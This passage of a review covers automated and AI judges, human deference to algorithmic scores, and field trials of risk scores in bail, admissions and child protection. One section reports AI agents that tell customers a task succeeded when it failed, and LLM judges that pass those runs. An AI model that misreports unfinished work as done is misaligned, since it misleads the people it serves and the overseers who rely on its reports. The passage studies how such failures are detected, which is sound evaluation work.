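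The researchers treated a judge as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs. The best judge, Claude-4.1-Opus, managed this on four of the eleven. Gemini-2.5-Pro was too lenient on eight, and GPT-5 was too harsh on eight. This is a test of averages, so a judge could pass it while rating half of the answers too high and the other half too low. Kappa, which compares ratings answer by answer, gives a different picture:

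| Pair of raters | Average kappa |
|---|---|
| The same model on repeated runs | 0.90 |
| Two different models | 0.53 |
| Two clinicians | 0.32 |
| A model and a clinician | 0.22 |

The clinicians' figure is low even though they discussed every difference of more than one point and removed the few they could not resolve. Compared with that figure, 0.22 is less bad than it first appears. The models agreed with each other much more than with the clinicians, which could mean that they noticed the same real qualities or made the same mistakes.

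The judges probably all made the same mistake when scoring whether answers avoided demographic bias. They gave practically every answer a perfect score, while the local clinicians saw bias in some of them. The researchers combined the judges into "juries", and the best jury matched the clinicians on five criteria. Combining a lenient judge with a harsh one can cancel their errors, but it cannot correct an error that all the judges make.

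Most of the judges also favoured long answers. For each standard step up in length, the odds of a higher rating rose by a factor of 1.2 for the clinicians, 2.6 for Claude and 3.4 for Gemini. GPT-5 matched the clinicians. The clinicians had their own preference for answers written by people, with 2.65 times the odds of giving them a higher rating. That may be bias, or they may have recognised something useful in their colleagues' answers that the models missed.

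In OpenAI's HealthBench, GPT-4.1 matched doctors on all 34 criteria, a much better result than Williams and colleagues found. But doctors had already done much of the judging by writing specific requirements for each case, such as naming a drug and its dose, and the model only had to check whether an answer met them. Williams and colleagues gave their AI judges a general guide and four examples, and they accept that more detailed instructions might narrow the gap. Their judges date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Cost is a strong reason to keep trying, since even the most expensive AI judge cost about 12 cents per answer, compared with $9.17 for a clinician.

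### Agents that report unfinished work as done

AI agents that carry out tasks, such as changing a flight booking, sometimes report success when they have failed. In one of Quinn and colleagues' cases, the booking system replied that the payment "does not add up", but the agent told the customer that the flight was booked. A language-model judge with general instructions marked the agent's work as a pass.

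Customer-service tasks test a judge better than essays do, because a database records the outcome, such as whether a booking exists. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. The agents failed in 1,730 of them and claimed success in 616 of those failures. Advani then gave judges a mixture of real and false successes. In a randomly chosen pair of one real and one false success, the best judge rated the false one as more suspicious 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the judges the full task specification did not help.

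The judges apparently took confident language as evidence that the agent had finished. A simple program that counted words and phrases, trained on conversations with known outcomes, reached about 83%. When each method flagged the 10% of conversations it rated most suspicious, the program caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. But about half of the program's flags were false alarms. It also did much worse when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so their results may not hold for current models.

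Automated judges do not always pass failed runs this readily. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), judges were right about 86 to 95% of the time on six sets of phone tasks, even when the researchers chose the judge for each set by its results on the other five. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found that general-purpose judges were too strict on web tasks. Between 77 and 89% of the runs they passed had succeeded, but they missed 35 to 65% of the successful runs. An institution therefore cannot assume that a judge will err in the same direction on a new kind of task.

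The harm a mistake does also depends on its direction. Failing a good run may mean repeating it, while passing a bad one leaves a customer without a flight. Quinn and colleagues rewrote their judge's instructions using runs with known outcomes, and the number of failed runs it passed fell from nine to six out of 52. Three cases are not much evidence, and the improvement in overall accuracy was not statistically significant, but it still makes sense to count the two kinds of mistake separately.

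Automated scoring can also miss defects because the scoring guide has no category for them. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that took food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100 test conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the automated quality check flagged none. The automated judge had written notes about suspected faults in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 concerned the shopping cart or the confirmation of an order, but the judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, and it put 113 of them under brand voice. The check that could block a faulty conversation did not use those scores, because the developers had connected it only to crashes and a few fixed tests. Closer agreement with human ratings of brand voice would not have added the missing category or connected the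 scores to the check.

### Errors that agreement hides

A high average rate of agreement can hide a mistake that affects one group. Suppose a program agrees with experts on 95% of 900 candidates from a majority group but on only 50% of 100 candidates from a minority group. Overall agreement is still 90.5%, but if every disagreement in the minority group is a mark that is too low, half of that group is marked down. E-rater similarly gave African American candidates lower scores than human readers did.

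Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, found this sort of one-sided error in judges of German hospital documents. All the judges had agreement coefficients above 0.9 for comprehensibility, yet the one examined most closely rated hospital reports an average of 0.88 points too high on this criterion. The coefficient gives partial credit for near misses, and a one-point error on a five-point scale still earns 94% of the credit. A judge can therefore score texts too high almost every time and still have a high agreement coefficient.

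Replacing the experts with this judge would have changed 57% of the ratings and the winner in 42% of the comparisons between two texts. The experts preferred the human-written discharge summary in 85% of comparisons, and the judge in 66%. Swapping the order of the two texts reversed 17% to 34% of the verdicts, depending on the judge. The 57% includes many differences of a single point, and individual experts did not match their panel perfectly either. The study covered only models that a hospital can run on its own computers, so stronger commercial models might do better.

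Pakull and colleagues also report that the judges diverged most from the experts where the experts were unanimous, which should be the clearest cases. This is partly because the paper's measure is stricter when experts agree. The judges' errors were slightly smaller on average in the unanimous cases.

Even a detailed breakdown by group and criterion treats the experts as correct. Suppose that each expert's rating is the sum of true quality, an error that all the experts share, such as a liking for long answers, and an error of the expert's own. If the three parts are independent and vary equally, the correlations are as follows:

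| Rater | Correlation with an expert's ratings | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| A second expert | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| A program that has the experts' shared error but no other | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| A program that measures quality perfectly | 0.58 | 1.00 |

Researchers who had only the first column would choose the program with the shared error. They would reject the perfect program because it agrees with the experts less than the experts agree with each other. The program they chose would still be better than an expert, but they could not tell that from the first column.

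When an automated score and an expert rating disagree, finding out which is right requires other evidence, such as the database in Advani's study or a closer look at the disputed cases. *Artificial Authority* describes a test in which researchers compared a GPT-4o judge with human reviewers of medical answers. When they examined the judge's ratings in detail, they found that it had caught errors the reviewers missed, including an answer that wrongly included drugs that are not asthma treatments. Comparing its ratings only with the reviewers' would have counted those catches as the judge's mistakes.

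## Laboratory experiments on deference to scores

An expert's rating is an independent check on a score only if the expert has not seen the score first. Experts often see it first, as when a doctor reads a scan with the software's result already on the screen. Experiments can measure how much this affects their ratings, because the researchers decide at random who sees a score, whether it is right and where people think it came from.

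### Weight on advice

In the standard experiment, a person makes an estimate, receives advice and then makes a final estimate. The result is the *weight on advice*:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first says 40, is advised 60 and settles on 50, their weight on advice is 10/20, or 0.5. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely.

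A high weight is not necessarily too high. Suppose the person's errors and the adviser's errors are independent and average out to zero, with variances of a and b. The most accurate final estimate then gives the advice a weight of

a / (a + b)

If the person and the adviser are equally accurate, the best weight on the advice is 0.5. If the adviser's typical error is a third of the person's, the adviser's error variance is a ninth as large and the best weight is 0.9. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, report that people usually move only 30 to 35% of the way toward another person's advice. This is too little when the adviser is as accurate as they are, so the usual mistake with human advice is to trust oneself too much.

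### Why people both prefer and reject algorithms

Logg and colleagues asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the true weight. Some were told that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, since the algorithm took the average of those guesses. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when it was attributed to an algorithm, and 30% when it was attributed to other people. For a first guess of 143 pounds, those averages would give final guesses of 152 and 149 pounds.

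The researchers call this preference *algorithm appreciation*. They found it again when people forecast how popular songs would be and guessed whom a stranger would find attractive. In the photograph task, deferring to the algorithm made people more accurate, though even 0.45 was too low given how good the advice was.

Four years earlier, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had reported what looks like the opposite in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In their first experiment, participants acted as admissions officers and forecast how well past business school applicants had done. Some first practised on 15 applicants. Depending on their group, they saw their own forecasts, a statistical model's, or both, and learned the true result each time. Others skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

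In a pattern called *algorithm aversion*, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even though it would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. Across five experiments, 610 of the 741 people who saw both sets of results saw the model do better, yet those 610 were still among the least likely to bet on it. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered people's confidence in it, but seeing their own larger mistakes had little effect on their confidence in themselves.

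Unrealistic expectations may be part of the reason. In one experiment, people forecast how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Those who had seen no results expected the model to get about 30 of the 50 ranks exactly right, but it got 6. A model that makes ordinary errors will disappoint people who expected far fewer. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because even people who thought the model more likely than they were to make perfect forecasts chose it less often if they had seen it perform (55%) than if they had not (63%).

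The two findings are compatible, mainly because Logg's participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. As Logg and colleagues point out, Dietvorst's participants also chose the model more often than the human when they had seen no results. Another reason is that Logg compared an algorithm's advice with other people's, whereas most of Dietvorst's participants had to choose between the algorithm and themselves. When Logg and colleagues offered that choice, the preference for the algorithm weakened. Someone with a weight on advice of 0.45 still trusts their own estimate slightly more, so they might well keep it if they had to choose.

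Logg and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people continued to prefer a computer's advice even after it had made mistakes. Control over the result also seems to matter. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the three researchers who had discovered the aversion found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. Staff may therefore rely on a score more if their institution lets them adjust it.

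Many scores, such as essay grades, are used under conditions closer to those in Logg's experiments than to those in Dietvorst's, because no later event shows whether the scores were right. People who don't see a score's mistakes have little reason to lose their initial confidence in it.

### Accepting wrong answers

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated result despite evidence that it is wrong. It can lead people to follow bad advice, or to overlook a problem because the system gave no warning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size and persistence of this bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result, and cites an experiment with 2,784 participants as one example.

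In that experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a suggested figure for greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves but told the workers that they came from an AI. The workers had to mark each suggestion as correct or incorrect, and half of them also had to enter the right value whenever they rejected one. The researchers scored the last seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions.

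The people who had to type a correction rejected fewer of the AI's suggestions, both right and wrong. The safety report describes only the effect on wrong suggestions, that people were less likely to correct the AI's errors when this took extra effort. The extra effort did not make them less accurate overall. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared after statistical adjustment.

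Among the 1,230 participants who had answered an earlier survey about their attitudes, those with a favourable view of AI accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate than sceptics. This result probably depends on how often the suggestions were wrong. Four in seven were wrong, so the experiment favoured sceptics: rejecting every suggestion would have given an accuracy of 57%, and accepting every one only 43%.

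Suppose a sceptic catches 75% of wrong suggestions but also rejects 35% of right ones, while an enthusiast catches 65% and rejects 25%. If four suggestions in seven are wrong, the sceptic is right 71% of the time and the enthusiast 69%. If only one in ten is wrong, the sceptic's accuracy falls to 66% and the enthusiast's rises to 74%. A workplace that picked sceptical reviewers because of this experiment might make more mistakes.

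Beck and colleagues also gave some people three correct suggestions at the start and others three wrong ones, but this had no effect on how people treated the remaining suggestions. That seems to conflict with Dietvorst's results. A likely explanation is that Dietvorst's participants learned the true answer after every forecast, while Beck's workers apparently got no feedback. Workers who didn't notice the early errors had no reason to trust the AI less.

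The workers may have accepted some errors because they did not know the right answer, rather than out of deference. They caught 82% of errors such as a changed digit, but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules. No group did the task without suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how many mistakes the suggestions caused.

### Cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The public group had all attended university and were 25 or younger. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

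Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right, the cadets followed wrong advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. For the rounds in which the AI was wrong, the researchers' statistical model gives rates of about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The analysis adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only crudely. The public also took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many more people had used AI.

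Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected right advice about 45% of the time, which they interpret as algorithm aversion. The figure is probably too high. Each member of the public had five easier rounds, and about 45% of rounds included AI advice, which comes to roughly 1,580 rounds with advice. The published percentages are out of 1,592, so they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. Someone who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would be counted as rejecting good advice.

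In both groups, it made little difference whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a willingness to take advice from anyone. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been through extensive testing as when it was still in training. The public hardly distinguished between the two.

### Specialists doing their own work

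Unlike the online workers and cadets, the 28 pathology professionals tested in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) were doing familiar work, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. They looked at 20 images of tissue and estimated the percentage of cells that were tumour cells. Pathologists routinely make such estimates because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour. At least two weeks later, the participants repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown.

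The AI improved their estimates on average:

| Average error, in percentage points | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| No countdown | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| 10-second countdown | 15.3 | 12.2 |

The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of genetic test. In 67 of the 560 decisions made with AI, the participant moved to the AI's side of that line. This corrected a wrong answer 29 times and made a right answer wrong 38 times. By this measure, following the AI did slightly more harm than good, even though the average error fell. Most estimates moved without crossing the line, and many of those moves were improvements. The 38 newly wrong estimates were far off, by an average of 24 points.

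Rosbach and colleagues describe this as an automation bias rate of about 7%, or 38 out of 560. But in many of the 560 decisions, the AI was right or the participant had already been wrong, so wrong advice could not have replaced a right answer. The rate must have been higher among cases where the expert was right and the AI was wrong. On the other hand, some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. Pathologists are known to disagree on these estimates, and one who repeats an estimate after two weeks may well give a different answer. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how often that happens.

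The participants moved about halfway toward the AI's estimate, and slightly further under the countdown. Those with more experience moved less. The difference between the lowest and highest of the four experience levels was about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, though only two participants were at the lowest level.

Other research mostly agrees that expertise reduces deference. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes algorithm aversion as often stronger among experts. In Logg's final experiment, national security professionals who regularly make forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did. This made them less accurate, because the advice was good. Experience seems to make people more resistant to advice in general, so they are less likely to be misled by a bad score but also benefit less from a good one. That fits the earlier finding that people who knew a lot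 about baseball did worse than others when they had a reliable rule to follow.

It is less clear whether specialists are better at telling good advice from bad. The pathology participants gave less weight to the AI's poorer estimates, but still moved their own estimates toward them. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found that studies of similar AI systems reached conflicting conclusions about whether experts show automation bias. They also found that many studies used tasks with no realistic context and did not test the system's intended users.

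In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), an AI that sometimes withheld its advice became more persuasive to experts and less persuasive to non-experts. A company that tested such a system only on the public could wrongly conclude that experts would find it less persuasive too.

### Numbers next to words

A number can also influence a decision even when it isn't a recommendation. For example, an employer may have to weigh each applicant's test score against a written reference. *Does counting change what counts?* (2024), by Linda Chang, Erika Kirgios and colleagues, reports 21 experiments on decisions of this kind, with about 23,000 participants.

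In one choice between two employees, the first was more likely to be promoted and the second was more likely to stay with the company. Some participants saw the chances of promotion as numbers and the chances of staying in a non-numerical form, such as a verbal description. Others saw the reverse. Participants shifted toward the employee who was better on whichever quality was expressed in numbers. Chang and colleagues call this *quantification fixation*. It also appeared when real money was at stake, in hiring tasks and donations to charity.

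The researchers switched which quality had the numbers, so the result cannot be due to people caring more about promotion than about staying. The effect also appeared when they replaced the words with graphics, which can be much more precise. This suggests that people were not just making a reasonable choice to rely on a number over a less precise phrase such as "quite likely". The researchers' explanation is that numbers are easier to compare. People can see at once that 70 is more than 60, but they have to read and interpret two favourable references.

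This reason for deference differs from the one in Porter's history, where people wanted numbers because they distrusted the experts. Here people can defer to a number without thinking it more objective, or even more accurate. An employer could believe that character matters more than test results and still choose the applicant with the higher score, because the difference in scores is the only one that is easy to see. Qualities the institution happened to measure would then have an advantage over those it didn't.

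### Mistaking a measure for a strategy

The accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler studied what they call *surrogation* in managers, the tendency to act as though a measure were the strategy it is supposed to represent. Suppose a company wants loyal customers and measures loyalty with a satisfaction survey. A manager who treats the survey result as loyalty itself might ask customers for top marks at the till and feel that the strategy was working.

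*Lost in Translation* (2012) had participants play managers and varied how the company paid them. Participants paid according to a single measure of the strategy were more prone to surrogation than those paid according to several, possibly because having several measures reminds people that none of them is the goal itself. A 2013 paper by the same researchers found less surrogation among people who had helped to choose the strategy.

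In surrogation, a manager confuses the measure with the goal, and may keep pursuing the measure after the bonus for it is gone. The writing teacher with a bonus for grammar, by contrast, may know that argument matters and neglect it for the money, so removing the bonus should help. Surrogation also differs from value capture, in which people adopt a measure as a personal goal. These are hard to tell apart outside the laboratory, because in each case the manager chases the number.

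### How the laboratory differs from work

These experiments were short and the stakes were low. Half of the cadets finished in 12 minutes or less, and the reward was 0.1% of the points in a course. Beck's workers received £1.95 for judging ten tables. Someone who checks hundreds of scores a day might get tired and stop looking closely, or might gradually learn which kinds of case the system gets wrong. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that their task may have been too short to show such changes.

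Wrong advice was also unusually common, because researchers need enough errors to study. Many scores in real use are right most of the time, which may make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when a system was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. If accuracy does make people less watchful, an experiment in which half the advice is wrong could underestimate how often people miss a rare error.

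Nobody in these studies had to explain an override to a manager or face a patient they had harmed. That kind of accountability could make people defer to scores either more or less. A pathologist who is responsible for a patient's treatment may check the AI more carefully than a volunteer would. But a professional who overrides a score and turns out to be wrong may be blamed, while one who followed the score can blame the system. Disagreeing also took less effort in the studies, where participants only had to type in a number, than it does in workplaces that require a written justification.

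*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out that most of this research also measures reliance by whether people get closer to a known right answer. Many decisions have no such answer. A judge deciding on bail, for example, has to weigh the risk of a new crime against the harm of jailing someone who has not been convicted. The same paper cites laboratory experiments by Green and Chen in which risk scores changed how heavily people weighed risk against other considerations. People can therefore predict more accurately with a score and still make decisions that work against a policy's aims. Field trials with admissions officers and judges come closer to decisions like these, because the participants are deciding real cases.

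## Professionals at work with scores

Judges, social workers and admissions officers usually see a score alongside other evidence and make the final decision themselves. Researchers have studied them deciding real cases, and in several places have randomised what they saw. The scores changed fewer decisions than most laboratory results suggest. Professionals who departed from a score sometimes corrected a mistake and sometimes introduced one.

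### One applicant, two scores

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reports an experiment at a highly selective US university during its 2021–22 admissions cycle. Standardised tests had become optional and applications had increased, so the university gave its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant. A model of the university's past decisions predicted each applicant's chance of admission, and the score showed which tenth, or decile, of applicants that prediction placed them in. Officers could use the score to decide which applications to read first and to avoid overlooking strong ones. The university set no cut-off score for admission or rejection.

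The researchers built two models by the same method, one trained on a single year of decisions and the other on that year and the year before. The two were about equally accurate, but they put 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants in different deciles, and those applicants' two scores were about two deciles apart on average. Researchers call this *predictive multiplicity*, and it means that a person's score depends partly on choices that have nothing to do with them. For each applicant, the officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random, and did not know which model it was.

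Among the 14,305 applicants whose two scores differed, the university admitted about 4.4% of those shown with the higher score and 4.0% of those shown with the lower one. The difference is 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 points. That is compatible with no effect, but also with a fairly important one, since a rise from 4.0% to 5.1% would increase an applicant's chances by more than a quarter.

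If officers relied on the score, its effect should grow with the gap between the two scores, but it did not consistently do so. When the scores were three deciles apart, the university admitted 4.0% of applicants shown with the higher score and 1.6% of those shown with the lower. When they were five deciles apart, applicants shown with the higher score did worse, with 0.4% admitted against 4.7%. (The study's table gives some of these differences the wrong sign, but it also lists the admission rates.) This reversal is probably due to chance, because a better score is unlikely to hurt an applicant and only 462 applicants had scores five deciles apart.

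The trial varied which score officers saw, but every application came with one, so nobody knows what officers would have decided without a score. They may have ignored the scores, or relied on them but treated a difference of a decile or two as unimportant. The researchers call the scores consequential because the university admitted applicants with high scores at a higher rate. But they had trained the models to predict admission, so the same pattern would have appeared even if no officer had looked at a score.

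The lack of a cut-off also matters. If the university had rejected everyone below a certain decile, the choice of model would have decided the outcome for any applicant whom one model placed above the cut-off and the other below it.

### Bail with and without a risk score

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, that tested whether showing a judge a risk score matters. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses a person's age and criminal history to predict whether they will miss court or commit a new crime if released before trial. A local formula turns these predictions into a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return. Court staff gave the judge the PSA only when the case number was even. In every case the judge also had a police officer's account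 of the arrest, and sometimes heard from lawyers about the person's job and family.

In the first 1,891 cases, the judge released about three-quarters of people without cash bail whether or not the PSA was available. This unchanged total concealed changes in opposite directions, which appear in the counts published by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

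| PSA's recommendation | Judge set cash bail without seeing it | Judge set cash bail after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Release on a signature | 15% | 11% |

Seeing the recommendation raised agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, to about 75%.

To judge whether these were better decisions despite the usual gap in bail records, the researchers counted two kinds of mistake: releasing someone who then offends, and setting bail for someone who would have been harmless. The second kind can be rewritten:

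bail for harmless people = all harmless people − harmless people released

The share of people who are harmless is unknown, but it should be the same in both groups because the judge received the PSA in a random half of cases. It therefore cancels out when one group's mistake rate is subtracted from the other's. Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate. The judge's decisions had moved slightly toward the PSA's recommendations, but they estimated that following every recommendation would have produced more mistakes about missed court dates and violent crime than the judge made, mostly by imposing bail on harmless people.

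*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results, which confirm that the PSA changed some decisions. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, it lowered the share released on a signature from 58% to 45%. But it had no detectable effect on new crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. Danser and colleagues tentatively suggest that the PSA was poor at separating risky people from safe ones in Dane County, and that bail rarely changed anyone's behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of people would offend or miss court under a lenient decision but not under a stricter one, in which case even perfect predictions could have achieved little.

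*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) argues that risk scores in general predict what will happen if nobody intervenes, but a judge also needs to know whether intervening would help. It uses data from a second PSA trial, with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. When the PSA recommended release, judges who had not seen it set cash bail about 80% of the time, compared with about 72% for judges who had. The decisions made with the PSA look better the more harm one thinks cash bail does.

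### Wrong scores at a child protection hotline

In 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave workers at its child protection hotline a score from 1 to 20 for each report of abuse or neglect. The score used county records to estimate how likely the children were to be reported again or placed in foster care. If the estimated risk of foster care was above a certain level, the system labelled an investigation mandatory, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to decide otherwise. A technical fault sometimes caused the screen to show the wrong score, which made it possible to study how workers responded to errors that no one could ethically have introduced on purpose.

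*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Among cases shown with a score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. They were less successful with scores that were too high, which they seemed to discount only at the top of the scale. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, and 57% of those given that label by mistake.

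The workers may not have noticed that any score was wrong. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so they may have given those sources more weight than the score. They did take the tool into account, however. After its introduction they investigated about 45% of cases, as before, but chose more of those with high scores and fewer of those with low ones. Whether or not they noticed the errors, automatically following the displayed scores would have left more children whose correct scores were high uninvestigated.

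Apart from earlier cases, the Allegheny study has no comparison group without the tool. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides one, from a trial in a Colorado county that randomised whether teams of social workers saw a similar score for 4,681 children. Children whose teams could see the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries. That result alone is suggestive (p = 0.07), but an index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also fell slightly (p = 0.046). Repeat reports and foster-care placements did not change significantly, though the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in placements.

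The teams achieved this without following the score. They investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who did not, but no more families overall and no more of the children with high scores. The score summarised a family's history but took no account of the new allegation, which the team read out before looking at the score. Notes from the meetings suggest that, with the history already summarised, teams talked more about what had changed in the family. It is plausible that this protected the children, but the notes cannot prove it.

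The Colorado result is the best evidence here that a score can improve expert decisions. A researcher who measured only compliance, by checking whether high-scoring children got more investigations, would have concluded that the score did nothing.

### Overrides and racial gaps

Discretion can also narrow or widen differences between groups. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened in Allegheny County if the tool alone had decided which families to investigate. After the county supplied better data, they published corrected figures in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

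| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (estimate) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The researchers conclude that workers reduced the tool's racial disparity, which matches the last two rows. The first row suggests the workers played a less active role, because their gap was almost the same before they had the tool. The tool alone would also have investigated more children in both groups, and a stricter threshold might have produced a different gap.

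The correction also reversed the finding that the tool alone was more accurate than the workers. Accuracy in the original analysis was 51.0% for the tool and 46.5% for the workers; in the new one it was 48.4% and 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their data can show which was better. Accuracy is also hard to define here, because it depends on later events such as foster-care placement, which an investigation can itself bring about.

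Alex Albright studied a Kentucky bail reform that set a recommended default based on each defendant's risk score. Judges' overrides of the default widened a racial gap. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reports that judges were more likely to override the default with harsher conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. De-Arteaga and colleagues report from the same study that the gap also widened because judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often.

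That second cause can create a gap even if every judge is impartial. Suppose a score recommends release for everyone. In one county, 90 of 100 defendants are white, 10 are Black, and judges follow the recommendation 80% of the time. In another, 50 of 100 defendants are white, 50 are Black, and judges follow it 50% of the time. Across the two counties, judges release 69% of white defendants and 55% of Black defendants, although neither county treats the two groups differently.

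Virginia gave its judges risk scores for sentencing, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges responded to the scores, but neither public safety nor imprisonment rates detectably improved. In an earlier version of the paper, they also reported that people with higher scores got longer sentences, and they saw signs that judges used the scores less over time.

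Some of the Virginia judges' departures from the recommendations had a defensible purpose. The judges were lenient with young defendants who had high scores, perhaps because they thought young people less blameworthy, which a prediction of reoffending cannot take into account. But *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and AI, reports that they also gave Black defendants longer sentences than the recommendations implied. In a tentative simulation the review describes, following every recommendation shortened sentences and reduced imprisonment, but slightly increased reoffending. The judges therefore seem to have prevented much of what the state wanted the scores to achieve.

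Judges who override a score also differ in how well they use other information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 bail judges by Victoria Angelova and colleagues, in which some judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations. These judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will misbehave before trial.

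### Why professionals moved less than volunteers

In laboratory experiments, people often moved about halfway toward an algorithm's estimate. The bail trials allow a rough comparison. In Dane County, seeing the recommendation reduced the judge's disagreements with it by nearly a fifth. In Utah, seeing the recommendation reduced by about a tenth the number of cases in which judges set cash bail despite a recommendation to release.

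Part of this difference probably comes from the kind of answer people had to give. Someone can revise an estimate from 40 to 50, but a judge who becomes slightly less worried about a defendant may still set bail. In a laboratory study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, volunteers predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw algorithmic advice, and changed their predictions in only 7% of cases. On yes-or-no questions like these, the laboratory and the courtroom look fairly similar.

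Dyevre and Shahvaroughi go too far in concluding that judges show no sign of relying too much on these tools, and that this should ease fears of automation bias. A small average effect does not show that judges reject the wrong recommendations and accept the right ones, and the Dane County judge moved toward recommendations that were, on the whole, worse than the judge's own decisions. Only the Allegheny study looked directly at scores known to be wrong.

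None of these field studies compared experts with novices doing the same job, so they can't show whether expertise explains the limited deference to scores. That explanation would fit the laboratory finding that experienced people give advice less weight. The Allegheny workers had learned to make decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would correct its errors equally well. If not, a score could gradually displace judgement as experienced staff leave.

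High stakes may make people more careful, but no study here varied them, and they did not prevent the unequal overrides in Kentucky.

There is better evidence that professionals depart from scores because they have information the scores leave out. Social workers in both counties knew what the caller had alleged, and the better bail judges seem to have used facts the algorithm lacked. But extra information cannot be the whole reason. In Utah, judges worked from paper files, without a hearing, and still rejected most of the PSA's recommendations to release. They may have had a stricter policy than the people who wrote the recommendations.

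How a score is built into the work probably matters a great deal, although the evidence is again indirect. The admissions officers had a rough guide with no cut-off, and the Colorado teams heard the allegation before they saw a number. Allegheny County put more pressure on its workers by requiring a supervisor's approval. After the tool was introduced, workers investigated 71% of the cases that should have had the mandatory label, up from 58% of similar cases before. But they investigated these cases about as often when the fault had given them a much lower score, so it is unclear how much the approval rule contributed.

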